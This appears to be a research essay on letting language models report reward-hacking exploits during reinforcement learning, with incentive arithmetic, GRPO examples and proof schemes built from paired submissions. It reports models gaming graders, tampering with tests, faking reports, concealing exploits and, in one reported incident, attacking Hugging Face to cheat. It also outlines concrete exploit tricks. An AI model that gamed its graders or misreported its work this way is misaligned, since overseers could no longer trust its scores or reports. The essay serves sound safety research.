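# Checking a Model's Claim That It Has Found an Exploit

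## Reward hacking, reports of it, and the cost of checking them

Reward hacking means earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the intended task. Language models do it during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Since 2025, several people have proposed letting a model report such a flaw and rewarding it if the report is true. This requires a way to tell true reports from false ones. Each check must also use few resources, because a training run includes a great many attempts and any of them could end in a report.

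### Training against a grader

To train a model this way, a developer needs tasks and, for each task, a grader, which is a program or sometimes another model that scores attempts. The model attempts the task several times, the grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. The process scales because nobody has to read the attempts.

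In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes how it makes coding tasks that a script can grade. The team takes a past change to a public software project and separates the part that fixes a fault from the part that adds tests. It restores the faulty version of the project and asks the model to repair it. The script then runs the tests and returns pass or fail. Before using a task, the team confirms that the script fails the faulty version and passes the version with the original fix. This check doesn't establish how the script will grade anything else a model might submit.

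Some of those other versions pass without repairing the code. The script tests only the code's final state, so a model can find the original fix in the project's history or online, edit the tests, or write code that handles only the visible test cases. An exploit is a flaw of this kind together with the way of using it. In an automated review of one Qwen model's attempts, the team found that the model retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.32% of them. Those attempts passed 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all attempts. Tampering with the test machinery was more common (8.25% of attempts), but those attempts passed only 41.47% of the time, perhaps because the model resorted to tampering on tasks it was already failing. Much of the attempted cheating therefore fails, but training will reinforce the methods that pass the tests.

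*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that "hacking" is a misleading word because training works as intended when it finds whatever earns the most reward. The fault is in the reward, which doesn't correctly describe what the developer wanted.

### Why laboratories care

A model that collects its reward by cheating does not learn the task. The Qwen Team's figures give some idea of how much learning is lost. The team added a filter that removes badly specified tasks and a monitor that watches for cheating. On three variants of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, the share of tasks the model passed by cheating then fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it passed cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If the two shares can be added, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to about 61%, even though clean passes rose by half. The team reports only the combined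 effect of the filter and the monitor, so the monitor can't be credited with the whole gain.

Learning to reward hack also seems to lead to other misbehaviour. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes work that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2025. In that work, learning to reward hack drastically raised the rates of deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Later training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a similar effect in Olmo-7b, a small open model, so the result doesn't seem limited to one company's training.

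According to Rogero, the damage from reward hacking reached outsiders in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests that OpenAI had set them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*, an essay written the following month, reports that some of the tasks were impossible because files they needed were missing. It adds that the models had no way to object, so cheating was the only way to get a reward.

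One remedy, inoculation prompting, permits the cheating during training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote the prompts in their training data to ask openly for the unwanted behaviour, such as code that works on the supplied test cases but fails on other inputs. The model then learns from examples of following an instruction, and shows less of the behaviour under ordinary prompts. Why this works is still poorly understood, and the protection is incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment with eight copies of GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code under a prompt calling the model a malicious, evil assistant. The copies still misbehaved later under some harmless-looking prompts. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* adds that a developer with only a general idea of the trait to prevent may do no better with inoculation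 than with other changes to the training signal. Permission alone also leaves the exploit in the grader, and the model still isn't learning the task.

### Letting the model report the flaw

Penalizing reward hacking is the obvious alternative to permitting it, and it can work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares several remedies, including penalties, on a small Qwen model, and the best of them matched the performance of training without a loophole. But a penalty requires someone to detect the cheating. The model that found the exploit is often best placed to point it out, and proposals to have models report exploits are based on this.

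Jude Stiel proposed an early version of this idea on the forum LessWrong in 2025, suggesting that a separate model be trained only to reward hack and to explain each exploit thoroughly. The grader provides part of the evidence without extra work, since its score shows whether the claimed exploit earned a high score. Stiel also noted that a model might cheat this scheme by solving the task honestly, obscuring the solution, and presenting it to the judge as an exploit.

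Around August 2025 Caleb Biddulph, a fellow of the research programme MATS, described a simpler procedure. The developer does one training run with a prompt that asks the model to look for unintended exploits, write "CHEAT:" and an explanation whenever it finds one, and then use it. The developer then searches the transcripts for that word, checks which exploits are real, fixes the tasks and trains again with a normal prompt. Biddulph says he barely tested this, though it worked in the one environment he had. A person can check the reports without hurry between the two runs, since checking is urgent only when the reward for a report feeds back into the same run.

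*Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, which Roger Dearnaley published on 21 February 2026 and marked as untested, proposes giving a model a tool during training to report tests that could be cheated. An accepted report would earn more reward than passing the test. Dearnaley starts from the common explanation that reward hacking spreads because rewarding a model for cheating, which a helpful and honest assistant would not do, pushes it towards a character that would cheat. He argues that an honest person who noticed that a test could be cheated would tell whoever set it, so the model should be able to do the same. He thought that an outside team would struggle to test the idea without a frontier laboratory's cooperation.

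The Hugging Face incident revived the subject. A LessWrong post from August 2026 proposed rewarding models for probing their training environments for weaknesses (red-teaming), though its author also lacked the means to test the idea. In this version, the model finishes its work and learns its score before the training update. If the score looks higher than the work deserves, the model may withdraw the submission and file a bug report. If the report is true, the model earns more than it would have for the submission, and the developers fix the flaw. The model is punished for a false report. Later that month, *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* broadened the idea into a right of appeal that covers impossible and ambiguous tasks as well as faulty graders.

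Apart from Biddulph's small trial, these proposals came without experiments. Commenters on the August post quickly focused on the problem that matters most here: the scheme needs a way of verifying the reports that is robust and takes little effort.

### Four costs

Whether such a way exists depends on four costs that are easy to confuse. Suppose the task is to speed up a large numerical program, and the grader accepts any fast submission whose output matches a stored file of correct results. The model happens to have permission to read that file.

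Doing the task means understanding the program and rewriting its slow parts, which might take an expert days. Finding the exploit might take one command that lists a folder's contents. Reporting it takes a paragraph of explanation and two short scripts, one that copies the stored file and passes, and an otherwise identical one without the copying line that fails. Checking the report means running the grader twice and reading a few lines.

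The reporting schemes rely on the principle that writing the report and checking it must each take far less work than doing the task, although finding the exploit may take a lot of work.

Reinforcement learning does not penalise a model for the effort of writing a report, but a report that takes long and delicate work is more likely to contain a mistake or run out of room, so training will favour some other course. Dearnaley makes the same point and allows an exception where the reward for an accepted report is large enough to compensate. There is some evidence that models can describe exploits without much trouble. Biddulph and Carroll improved a model's reward by automatically rewriting its instructions, without changing its weights. The resulting instructions described reward-hacking strategies in highly readable language, though they did not include the proof that a full report would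 need.

The developer has to check every report, whether it is true or false. Willison (2026) quotes Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, on the AI-written security reports that open-source projects used to receive. Mozilla says that anyone could easily ask a model to find a "problem" in code, but responding to the result was slow and expensive. It adds that the reports have since become very good, partly because the models improved. A training run would multiply the burden because many attempts run in parallel. If a person had to review every report and training stopped for each one, the reviews could hold up the whole run before the model learned to stop filing bad ones. Developers can reduce this work by requiring evidence that a machine can test. A claim alone is not enough, because models readily claim a successful hack without demonstrating it, as Brumley observes in AI Engineer's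 (2026) material on security training.

A model that reports an exploit has already done the work of finding it. If exploits are harder to find than the task is to do, the model will mostly do the task, and no harm follows. Exploits can be hard to find. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes models that learned reward hacking very slowly, if at all, unless a prompt told them to look for it. A run without reports therefore doesn't prove that the grader is sound, because the model may never have looked for an exploit.

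### A narrower claim than "checking is easier than doing"

Dearnaley expects writing and checking a report to be easier even than finding the exploit, "just on the general principle that checking work is normally easier than doing it". That principle is broader and less certain than the one his scheme needs.

Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* sorts tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to solve. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, and checking someone else's data-processing code takes about as much work as writing it. Other tasks take more work to check than to do. Verifying every statement in an essay can take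 longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

Checking a solution has usually been easier than producing one. *The Verification Horizon* argues that this is reversing for coding agents, as models produce complex solutions more easily than anyone can reliably verify them. This would be a problem for reporting schemes if they depended on checking being easier in general.

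To judge a report of the kind described above, one only has to confirm that an answer is plainly wrong and that the grader passed it, rather than decide whether a plausible answer is right, as with an ordinary submission. One bad output is enough to show that a program is wrong, whereas showing that it is right means accounting for every possible input. A judge who doesn't know how to speed up the numerical program can still see that a script that copies the results file hasn't done so. Checking the report can therefore stay easy even when checking the task becomes very hard, as long as the exploit lets through obviously bad answers. Not every exploit does, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* says only that the gap between producing and verifying "often, but not always exists".

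Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. Anyone can mark a competition mathematics problem with an answer key, and good test cases let people check code without reading it. A model that has already found a flaw can do this preparation for the judge by writing a good report. But the coding graders described above also rely on test cases prepared in advance, and models can exploit whatever those tests leave out. Once accepted reports earn rewards, models can exploit gaps in the judge's procedure in the same way.

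### The whole check in outline

Dearnaley's proposal supplies most of the parts, and the later discussion adds the repair in the third step.

1. The model files a report, either in place of an attempt or alongside one, which explains the exploit and how to use it.
2. It attaches paired submissions: two plainly wrong answers that differ by a few lines, of which the grader passes one and fails the other.
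3. If the demonstration fails or leaves doubt, a second model tries to use the exploit from the written report, which is a replay. The developer can also repair the grader and see whether the exploit stops working.
4. A judge compares the explanation with the evidence and accepts or rejects the report. Dearnaley suggests a committee of models, with a human to confirm what they accept.
5. An accepted report earns its reward, and the developer fixes the task or withdraws it. After an occasional honest mistake, Dearnaley would set the same task again without the option to report; a model that makes a habit of false reports would pay a penalty.
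6. Throughout training the developer mixes in secured tasks, believed free of exploits, to catch false reports, and planted-loophole tasks, each with a known exploit, to see whether the model reports the exploit or uses it.

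## When an honest report pays best

A reward for reports helps only if true reports earn more than cheating and false reports earn less than honest work. Simple arithmetic shows how large the reward should be and how accurate the judge has to be. The values below are illustrative, except for the reward of 1.1 for an accepted report, which Dearnaley suggested.

### The two conditions

Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. An honest attempt passes with probability s, and an attempt that uses the exploit passes with probability h, so s and h are also the average rewards for each kind of attempt. The model gets a reward of B for a report the judge accepts and a penalty of c for one the judge rejects.

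Take a model that has found a real exploit. If the judge accepts reports of real exploits with probability a, reporting earns B in a fraction a of cases and loses c in the rest. Training favours reporting over cheating when

aB − (1 − a)c > h.

Now take a model that has found nothing, working on a task with a sound grader. It can still invent an exploit, and the judge will believe it with probability f. Training favours the honest attempt when

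fB − (1 − f)c < s.

Rearranging shows that the judge is accurate enough when a is above (h + c)/(B + c) and f is below (s + c)/(B + c). With B = 1.1, no penalty and an exploit that works nine times in ten, the judge must accept at least 82% of reports of real exploits. If honest attempts pass one time in ten, it must also accept fewer than about 9% of false reports.

A higher B makes the condition on true reports easier to meet and the condition on false reports harder. A higher c does the reverse. Raising both reduces the minimum gap needed between a and f, which is (h − s)/(B + c). The example needs a gap of 0.73, but with B = 2 and c = 1 it would need 0.27. In theory, then, a large B and c can make up for a mediocre judge. In practice, the same B and c have to work for tasks with very different s and h, and a large B makes the model learn less from ordinary passes, as a worked update below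 shows.

### The price of a demanding report

A model with a real exploit gets its report accepted with probability a, which depends on both the model's ability to write a sound report and the judge's accuracy. Let w be the chance that the model writes a sound report, and j the chance that the judge accepts a sound report. If the judge rejects all unsound reports, a = wj.

This example keeps B = 1.1, c = 0 and h = 0.9, and assumes the judge accepts 95% of sound reports. A model that writes a sound report nine times in ten earns 0.9 × 0.95 × 1.1, or about 0.94, by reporting, slightly more than the 0.9 it would earn by cheating. If it writes a sound report only half the time, reporting earns it about 0.52, far less than cheating. Even a perfect judge would raise that only to 0.55. For reporting to earn more than cheating, the developer would have to raise B above about 1.89, and f would then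 have to stay below about 0.05 on the hard task instead of 0.09.

At B = 1.1 the break-even value of w is about 0.86, which leaves little room for extra requirements. Suppose a report needs both a working pair of submissions and a correct explanation of the flaw, and the model gets each right nine times in ten, independently. Then w is 0.81, and cheating has the higher expected reward. The developer may have good reasons for both requirements, but each one lowers the expected reward for an honest report.

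The inequality is stricter than Dearnaley's requirement that reporting be easier than the task. Once a model has found an exploit, the alternative to reporting it is using it, which may take only one more command. If the model's reports succeed half the time and it solves the task one time in ten, reporting is far easier than the task but still a worse option than an exploit that works nine times in ten. When the exploit is reliable, the model has to be able to write an acceptable report almost as reliably.

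Penalties add to the difficulty because they also fall on honest models that write poor reports. With w = 0.9, cheating becomes the better choice again if c is above about 0.28.

### Hard tasks and free second attempts

The limit on f is lower for harder tasks, so they need a stricter check. With B = 1.1 and no penalty, the judge can accept at most 45% of false reports on a task that honest attempts pass half the time. At a pass rate of one in ten the limit is 9%, and at one in a hundred it is 0.9%. On an impossible task, like some of those in the Hugging Face incident, honest work earns nothing, so a false report is worthwhile if it has any chance of fooling the judge.

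*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* predicts that simply rewarding appeals would lead to many false ones. Some would be made up, and others would come from a model mistaking a difficult task for an impossible one. Dearnaley suggests making some of the secured tasks particularly difficult, which would help a developer measure f where it matters most.

His rule for occasional mistaken reports, a second attempt at the same task and normally no update, is lenient toward honest mistakes, but it also lets a model file a false report with nothing to lose. The model receives B with probability f, and otherwise makes the honest attempt it could have made at the start. Its average reward is fB + (1 − f)s, which is f(B − s) more than s. Since B is larger than s, filing a false report first raises the average reward whenever f is above zero. With f = 0.05 and s = 0.1, the average is 0.15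 instead of 0.10.

A small penalty removes the profit. The average becomes fB + (1 − f)(s − c), which is below s when

c > f(B − s)/(1 − f).

In the example, c has to exceed about 0.053. The honest reporter with w = 0.9 would then lose less than 0.01 on average. Dearnaley's penalty for habitual false reporting can work if it applies often enough. A penalty of 1 would suffice if it applied to more than one in nineteen rejected reports.

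Under the rule against updating on rejected reports, a false report would affect training only if it was accepted, and it would then make further false reports more likely. This would happen even if the training algorithm never linked the second attempt to the first.

*Institutional Design* offers an alternative to a fixed penalty. The model estimates the probability that its appeal will succeed and includes that estimate in the appeal. Its reward for writing the appeal depends on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so a lower score is better. If a bluff works 5% of the time, a model that claims 95% confidence has an average score of about 0.86, compared with about 0.05 for a model that reports 5%.

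This removes the benefit of overstating a weak case, but it doesn't reward finding anything. Even a well-judged appeal can lose a little, while staying silent loses nothing, so training could teach the model to stay silent. The essay's remedy is to force an appeal at random moments and penalise the model if it then gives a high probability to an appeal it hadn't chosen to make. The score also measures agreement with the judge rather than truth, so a model that correctly predicts the judge will believe a false report gets full marks.

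### One update, eight attempts

The inequalities compare average rewards, but an update's effect on a model also depends on the other attempts at the same task. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, compares each attempt with the others in its group. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about video, gives the standard formula, in which an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

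Suppose a model attempts one task eight times. In four attempts it uses an exploit and earns a reward of 1, in one it files a report that the judge accepts and earns 1.1, and in three it fails and earns 0. The average reward is 0.6375 and the standard deviation is about 0.495.

| Attempt | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted report | 1 | 1.1 | 0.93 |
| Exploit | 4 | 1 | 0.73 |
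| Failure | 3 | 0 | −1.29 |

The honest report has the largest advantage, as intended, but the update also reinforces all four exploits. Their advantages add up to about 2.9, roughly three times the report's, so cheating may well become more common at first. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses a version of the formula with a slightly larger standard deviation, which would give advantages of 0.87 for the report and 0.69 for each exploit and lead to the same conclusion.

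The failures cause this by pulling the average well below 1, so anything that earns 1 gets a positive advantage. If the group had seven exploits, one accepted report and no failures, the report's advantage would be 2.65 and each exploit's would be −0.38. But with a bonus of only 0.1, one failure in a group of eight is enough to give every exploit a positive advantage.

A bigger bonus could fix this, but it would have to be very large. In the example, B would have to reach 4 before the exploits' advantage fell to zero and training stopped reinforcing them. An honest solution in the same group also earns 1, so its advantage would then be zero too, and the model would learn nothing from solving the task.

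Rescoring is more promising. Once the judge has accepted the report, the developer knows what the exploit looks like and can find the other attempts that used it. If the developer changes those four attempts' scores to 0 before the update, the report's advantage rises to 2.65 and every other attempt's falls to −0.38. Dearnaley suggests something similar on a larger scale. Judges would look back through earlier passes on the faulty task, and if too many had used the exploit, the developer would return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). Rescoring within the group would avoid losing some of the training done since that checkpoint, but the update would have to wait for the judge.

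Group comparison also makes false reports more dangerous on hard tasks. An accepted false report has an advantage of 2.65 among seven failures, but only 0.63 among six passes and one failure.

Lyu and colleagues found a similar effect for ordinary exploits. They trained a small model on math problems graded by other language models, some of which accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The model learned to exploit the grader only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy ones.

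The same experiments show that a behaviour has to occur before training can reinforce it. For each kind of worthless answer, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the untrained model produced it by how often the grader accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where an exploit took hold, the first exploit to take hold had the highest product. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six of them. The researchers had to fine-tune the model to produce these answers because it hardly ever did so by itself. They tested only one small model on one kind of problem.

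If reports follow the same pattern, a large B has no effect on a model that never reports. If 1% of attempts are reports and the rest are successful exploits, about 92% of groups of eight will contain no report. Every attempt in such a group earns 1, so the update changes nothing. The developer would need a prompt or a tool that makes reports reasonably common from the start.

### Whether the model has to want the reward

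A commenter on the August 2026 proposal objected that a model doesn't naturally prefer high-reward updates. If so, telling it that reports earn more reward than cheating would have no effect unless further training taught it that preference, and that training could also be open to reward hacking.

The objection comes from Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before it, and that a model trained this way need not come to value reward itself. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its habits of recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin, but doesn't necessarily make it want the reward button pressed.

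A reporting scheme can work even on a model that is indifferent to reward. In the eight attempts, training makes the report more likely because it scored 1.1 when the average was 0.64, whether the model wrote it to earn reward, to be helpful or by chance. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes a similar point more generally: training favours patterns of thought that lead to behaviour that gets them selected.

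Turner's point does count against the more optimistic view that the model will learn that reports earn more reward and stop cheating. In the example, the exploits also scored above average, so training reinforced them too. Training shifts the model from exploits to the higher-reward reports only gradually, and only if the model keeps producing reports.

Some models may nevertheless reason about reward. In a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner says he now considers this more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already understand the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. He still thinks that in most of what people call reward hacking, models find unintended solutions to the task rather than pursue the reward signal. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged its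 model Claude towards modifying its own reward function, which Claude did in 8 of 33,000 trials. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives more weight to the possibility that models seek reward, because that goal is simple and requires no unnecessary reasoning about how to achieve something else.

A motive of this kind would mainly change how soon a model finds effective strategies. A comment on *Physics of RL*, a post about how reward-seeking might emerge, suggests that a model that reasons explicitly about reward may find them sooner. If the prompt says that reports earn more reward, such a model would probably start reporting early. It would also quickly notice if the judge accepted false reports, so the condition on f would matter sooner.

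### Three ways to reward a report

So far, the reward for the report has replaced the task score, as in Dearnaley's scheme. There are at least two other arrangements. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains and defends OpenAI's method of training models to write "confessions". After finishing a task, the model writes a second output about how well it followed its instructions, and a judge rewards this output for honesty alone. Another commenter on the August proposal suggested adapting this method to exploits by asking the model, as soon as the task ends, for any it knows about. Training would reward a valid report by reinforcing only the text that came after the task.

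| | Report replaces the task score | Separate confession | Bonus after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Dearnaley | Barak and colleagues | August 2026 discussion |
| Alternative to a true report | Use the exploit (worth h) | Deny having cheated | Say nothing (worth 0) |
| Alternative to a false report | Attempt the task (worth s) | Truthfully report no cheating | Say nothing (worth 0) |
| Reward for the cheating attempt | None if the model reports instead | Unchanged | Unchanged, or the developer drops the attempt from training |

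Dearnaley's arrangement is the only one of the three in which the reward for honesty competes directly with the reward for cheating. Its benefit is that a model can learn to report instead of cheating, and so never collect the dishonest reward. But the bonus also reinforces the search that led to the report. In GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage, as *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) explains. Dearnaley accepts that his scheme trains a model to look for ways to cheat and might make it better at cheating, which a less honest user could later abuse. He hopes that asking for this behaviour explicitly during training will make it less common elsewhere.

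#### OpenAI's confessions

With confessions, the model keeps the reward it earned on the task, even if it cheated. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and collect a reward without giving up the proceeds.

Barak and colleagues illustrate the incentives with a hard programming problem. An honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and an attempt to cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating maximises the task reward. The model then has to write its confession. Suppose a false denial also fools the judge of confessions half the time. Confessing truthfully still earns more reward on average if the judge can verify a truthful confession more than half the time. They think this is realistic, because a model that cheated deliberately can show how it did so, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching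 an answer for every possible fault.

With the same numbers, Dearnaley's scheme would need the judge to accept a true report about 45% of the time, which is no harder. But with a more reliable exploit, where cheating works 90% of the time, his scheme needs an acceptance rate of 82%, while the confession still only has to beat a denial that works half the time.

Confessions also avoid the incentive to invent exploits. A model that did nothing wrong can earn the confession reward by truthfully saying so, and a model with something to admit gets no bonus for it.

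Barak and colleagues tested part of this argument with tasks that set a word count for each sentence. They deliberately chose a weak model to both grade the answers and judge the confessions. This model was bad at counting, and the model in training learned to exploit that. In one example, the model in training had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the true length. In its confession, it reported adding these labels and failing to meet the word counts.

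During training, the weak model became less accurate at spotting answers that broke the rules, but the confessions it judged became more accurate, eventually approaching 100%. This is good evidence that an unreliable model can support honest confessions even while failing as a grader. It is weaker evidence for a scheme that rewards models for reporting exploits. The confessing model only had to admit that it had missed a word count, which is much simpler than demonstrating a flaw in a grader, and it could not earn a bonus by making a false accusation. Confessions also failed more often when the model had broken the rules out of confusion than when it had done so on purpose.

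A confession doesn't stop the cheating either. If the task reward stays in place, training keeps reinforcing the exploit the model confessed to.

#### Rewarding only what follows the task

The arrangement from the August discussion rewards exploit reports specifically, so false reports become a concern again. But the model can report only after its task reward is settled, so the alternative to either kind of report is saying nothing. A true report is better than silence if aB − (1 − a)c > 0, and a false one is worse if fB − (1 − f)c < 0. As long as a is larger than f, some value of c satisfies both conditions.

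This makes it much easier to require a demanding report. The model that wrote a sound report only half the time did far better by cheating under Dearnaley's scheme. It would now do best to report after cheating, as long as c is below about 1. If f is 0.05, a penalty c above about 0.058 is enough to deter false reports. The penalty can't be zero, because a model could then add a false report to every task and lose nothing.

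The arrangement depends on keeping the reward for the confession separate from the reward for the task. *Institutional Design* warns that if the confession reward is also applied to the text of the attempt, the model will learn to choose exploits that are easy to confess, just so it has something to confess. In GRPO, keeping the rewards apart means calculating a separate advantage for the text after the task. Even then the separation may be incomplete, since both rewards change the same weights. The essay raises this worry about training a model to predict whether its reports will succeed, which might teach it what the grader misses and make cheating easier.

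The developer must also decide what to do with the attempt that used the exploit. Keeping it in training at its original score preserves the incentive to report but reinforces the cheating. The commenter thought this might be acceptable when combined with inoculation prompting, though it could leave some tendency to cheat.

Dropping the reported attempt can make training reinforce unreported exploits slightly more, because each attempt is scored relative to its group. Suppose that five of eight attempts used an exploit, three failed, and one of the five was followed by an accepted report. If the developer keeps all eight, each exploit has an advantage of 0.77. If the developer drops only the reported attempt, each of the four remaining exploits has an advantage of 0.87. Dropping all five avoids this, but leaves three equal failures and therefore no update. The commenter also noted that a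 model that expects its attempt to be dropped has no incentive to do the task.

The remaining option is to penalise the attempt. The commenter advised against this because a penalty might train the model to use an exploit and then not report it. That may be difficult for a model with the same weights and the same text in its context, but the penalty would make training favour any concealment that worked.

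*Steering RL Training* compared remedies for reward hacking and found that penalising flagged attempts reduced it more than screening them out. But when the monitor that flagged the attempts was less accurate, penalties hurt the model's coding performance more than screening did. Because the flags came from monitors, the comparison doesn't settle whether a model would stop reporting exploits if its own reports led to the penalty.

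## Two nearly identical submissions as proof

A judge has to decide which reports are true, however the developer rewards them. In *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, Dearnaley asks for a description of the exploit and two short, plainly wrong submissions that differ by a few lines, where the grader passes only the one that uses the exploit. The judge reads the code around the difference and confirms that the difference matches the description and does nothing else.

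The submission without the exploit is the control, like the untreated group in a medical trial. Dearnaley doesn't argue for the requirements one by one, but each removes a different way a false report could look true.

### What each requirement rules out

In the earlier example of the slow numerical program, the exploit is to copy a stored file of correct results. A model could claim it can read this file when it can't, or when the file doesn't exist. If the developer runs a submission that relies on copying the file and the grader passes it, the model probably didn't make the file up.

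The submission might still have passed because it did the task, like the disguised solutions Stiel warned about, so the passing submission has to be plainly wrong.

A wrong answer that passes proves that the grader is faulty, but it doesn't show where the fault lies. The grader might pass anything that runs without crashing, with or without the copying line. The control rules this out, because it is just as wrong as the other submission and the grader fails it.

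The difference between the two submissions has to be small, because if they differed in fifty lines, any of those lines could have caused the pass. The submissions also have to be short. A changed line may work only in combination with code they share, so the judge has to read that code too.

Finally, a model might demonstrate one exploit and describe another. The developer would then repair a part of the grader that already worked and leave the real flaw in place. Comparing the description with the difference between the two submissions guards against this. It can also expose a changed line that does two things, such as copying the file and extending the time limit. An accurate description also helps with other tasks, since Dearnaley wants the developer to check every other task that might have the same flaw.

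### A faulty sorting grader

Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a list of numbers from smallest to largest. The grader runs the program on several lists but checks only that the output has the right length and that its first number is the smallest in the list.

The control replaces every number in the list with 0. The other submission replaces every number with the smallest one in the list. Given the list 3, 1, 2, a correct program would return 1, 2, 3. The control returns 0, 0, 0 and fails, while the other submission returns 1, 1, 1 and passes. Neither program sorts anything, and they differ in a single expression.

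Real graders have had flaws like this. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes a test of GenProg, a system that repairs programs by evolving their code. MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, because the tests didn't count an empty list as out of order. A pair for that grader could be one program that always returns an empty list and another that always returns 2, 1.

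The sorting pair doesn't prove the report's claim that the grader looks only at the length and the first number. A grader that checked whether every number in the output also appears in the input would give the same two results, since 1 appears in the list and 0 doesn't. A judge who can read the grader's code can settle the question immediately. Otherwise the model needs a better pair, and a method described below can find one automatically.

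### Showing that the answer is wrong

Anyone can see that a program returning 1, 1, 1 hasn't sorted a list, but a wrong patch to a large web framework is harder to spot. A judge who has to decide by reading the patch is grading the task again. The model can help by adding a counterexample, an input on which the passing submission gives a wrong answer.

For the sorting program, the counterexample is the list 3, 1, 2. The developer runs the submission, gets 1, 1, 1, and uses a short script to confirm that this isn't a rearrangement of the input. The model has to choose the list with a little care, because repeating the smallest number is correct for 4, 4, 4. For the numerical program, a counterexample would be a new dataset, for which the results in the stored file are wrong. In both cases the judge needs to know the right answer for only one input. An exploit that yields correct answers, such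 as finding the original fix online, has no counterexample and needs other evidence.

Coding tasks made from past software changes come with a reference solution, so a developer can partly automate this check. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did so for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of the software-repair benchmark. One model wrote patches intended to pass the tests without fixing the fault. For patches that passed and weren't copies of the reference, a second model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference solution, discarded any input whose results differed between the runs, and then ran it on the patch. A patch counted as an exploit only if it behaved differently from the reference.

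For some of the exploits, a control would need to differ in only one detail. One patch to the web framework Django returned the fixed value "memoryview", and another set certain security variables only for the exact file names used in the test. A control for the first could return a different word, and a control for the second could name a different file.

But a solution can behave differently from the reference without being wrong. Rajan also checked 873 solutions from an open coding model's training data that had passed their tests. Of these, 530 behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, but only 169 did so on an input that the task description mentioned. A model reviewed those 169 and judged 60 to be wrong and 91 to differ harmlessly, for example in ordering or formatting. It couldn't decide about the other 18. In 15 of the harmless cases, the solution followed the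 task description more closely than the reference did. No person checked these labels, and a second model judged somewhat more of the solutions wrong. Still, the gap between 530 and 60 is large enough to show that a counterexample should use an input the task description covers, and that the description should also determine the right answer.

### Four possible results

The developer runs both submissions through the real grader, which can give four results. For each result, the last column describes a sorting grader that would produce it.

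| With the exploit | Control | What follows | Example of such a grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The report's prediction is right: the change affects the verdict | Checks the length and the first number |
| Passes | Passes | The grader is faulty, but the change isn't the reason | Checks only the length |
| Fails | Fails | The pair reveals no flaw | Compares the output with the sorted list |
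| Fails | Passes | The grader is faulty, but the change has the opposite effect | Checks only the length, but has a filter against repeating the minimum |

A single wrong answer that passes proves the grader is faulty, so the developer should fix or withdraw the task after three of the four results. Only the pass/fail result supports the model's explanation.

When both submissions pass, the model has found a real flaw but explained it incorrectly. Its explanation was that the grader passes the answer because the first number is the minimum, but the answer also passes when the first number is not the minimum. The exception is when 0 is the smallest number in every list the grader uses. In that case the explanation is correct, and the control was badly chosen because it gets the first number right by accident. A control that returned −1 would have failed.

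Dearnaley doesn't say what reward a model should get for finding a real flaw but explaining it wrongly. Giving the full reward would teach the model that explanations don't matter, and the developer would waste time making repairs in the wrong place. Giving no reward would treat a useful discovery the same as a made-up flaw. A sensible compromise would be to withdraw the task, since it is certainly flawed, and let the model submit one corrected pair.

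When both fail, the model may have invented the exploit or made a mistake in using a real one. Dearnaley would then try a replay.

The reversed result, fail/pass, may only mean that the model mixed up its two submissions. The judge can check this by rereading the description with the labels swapped. If the description still doesn't fit the submissions, the control passed for a reason the model didn't notice.

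### When the change makes the answer correct

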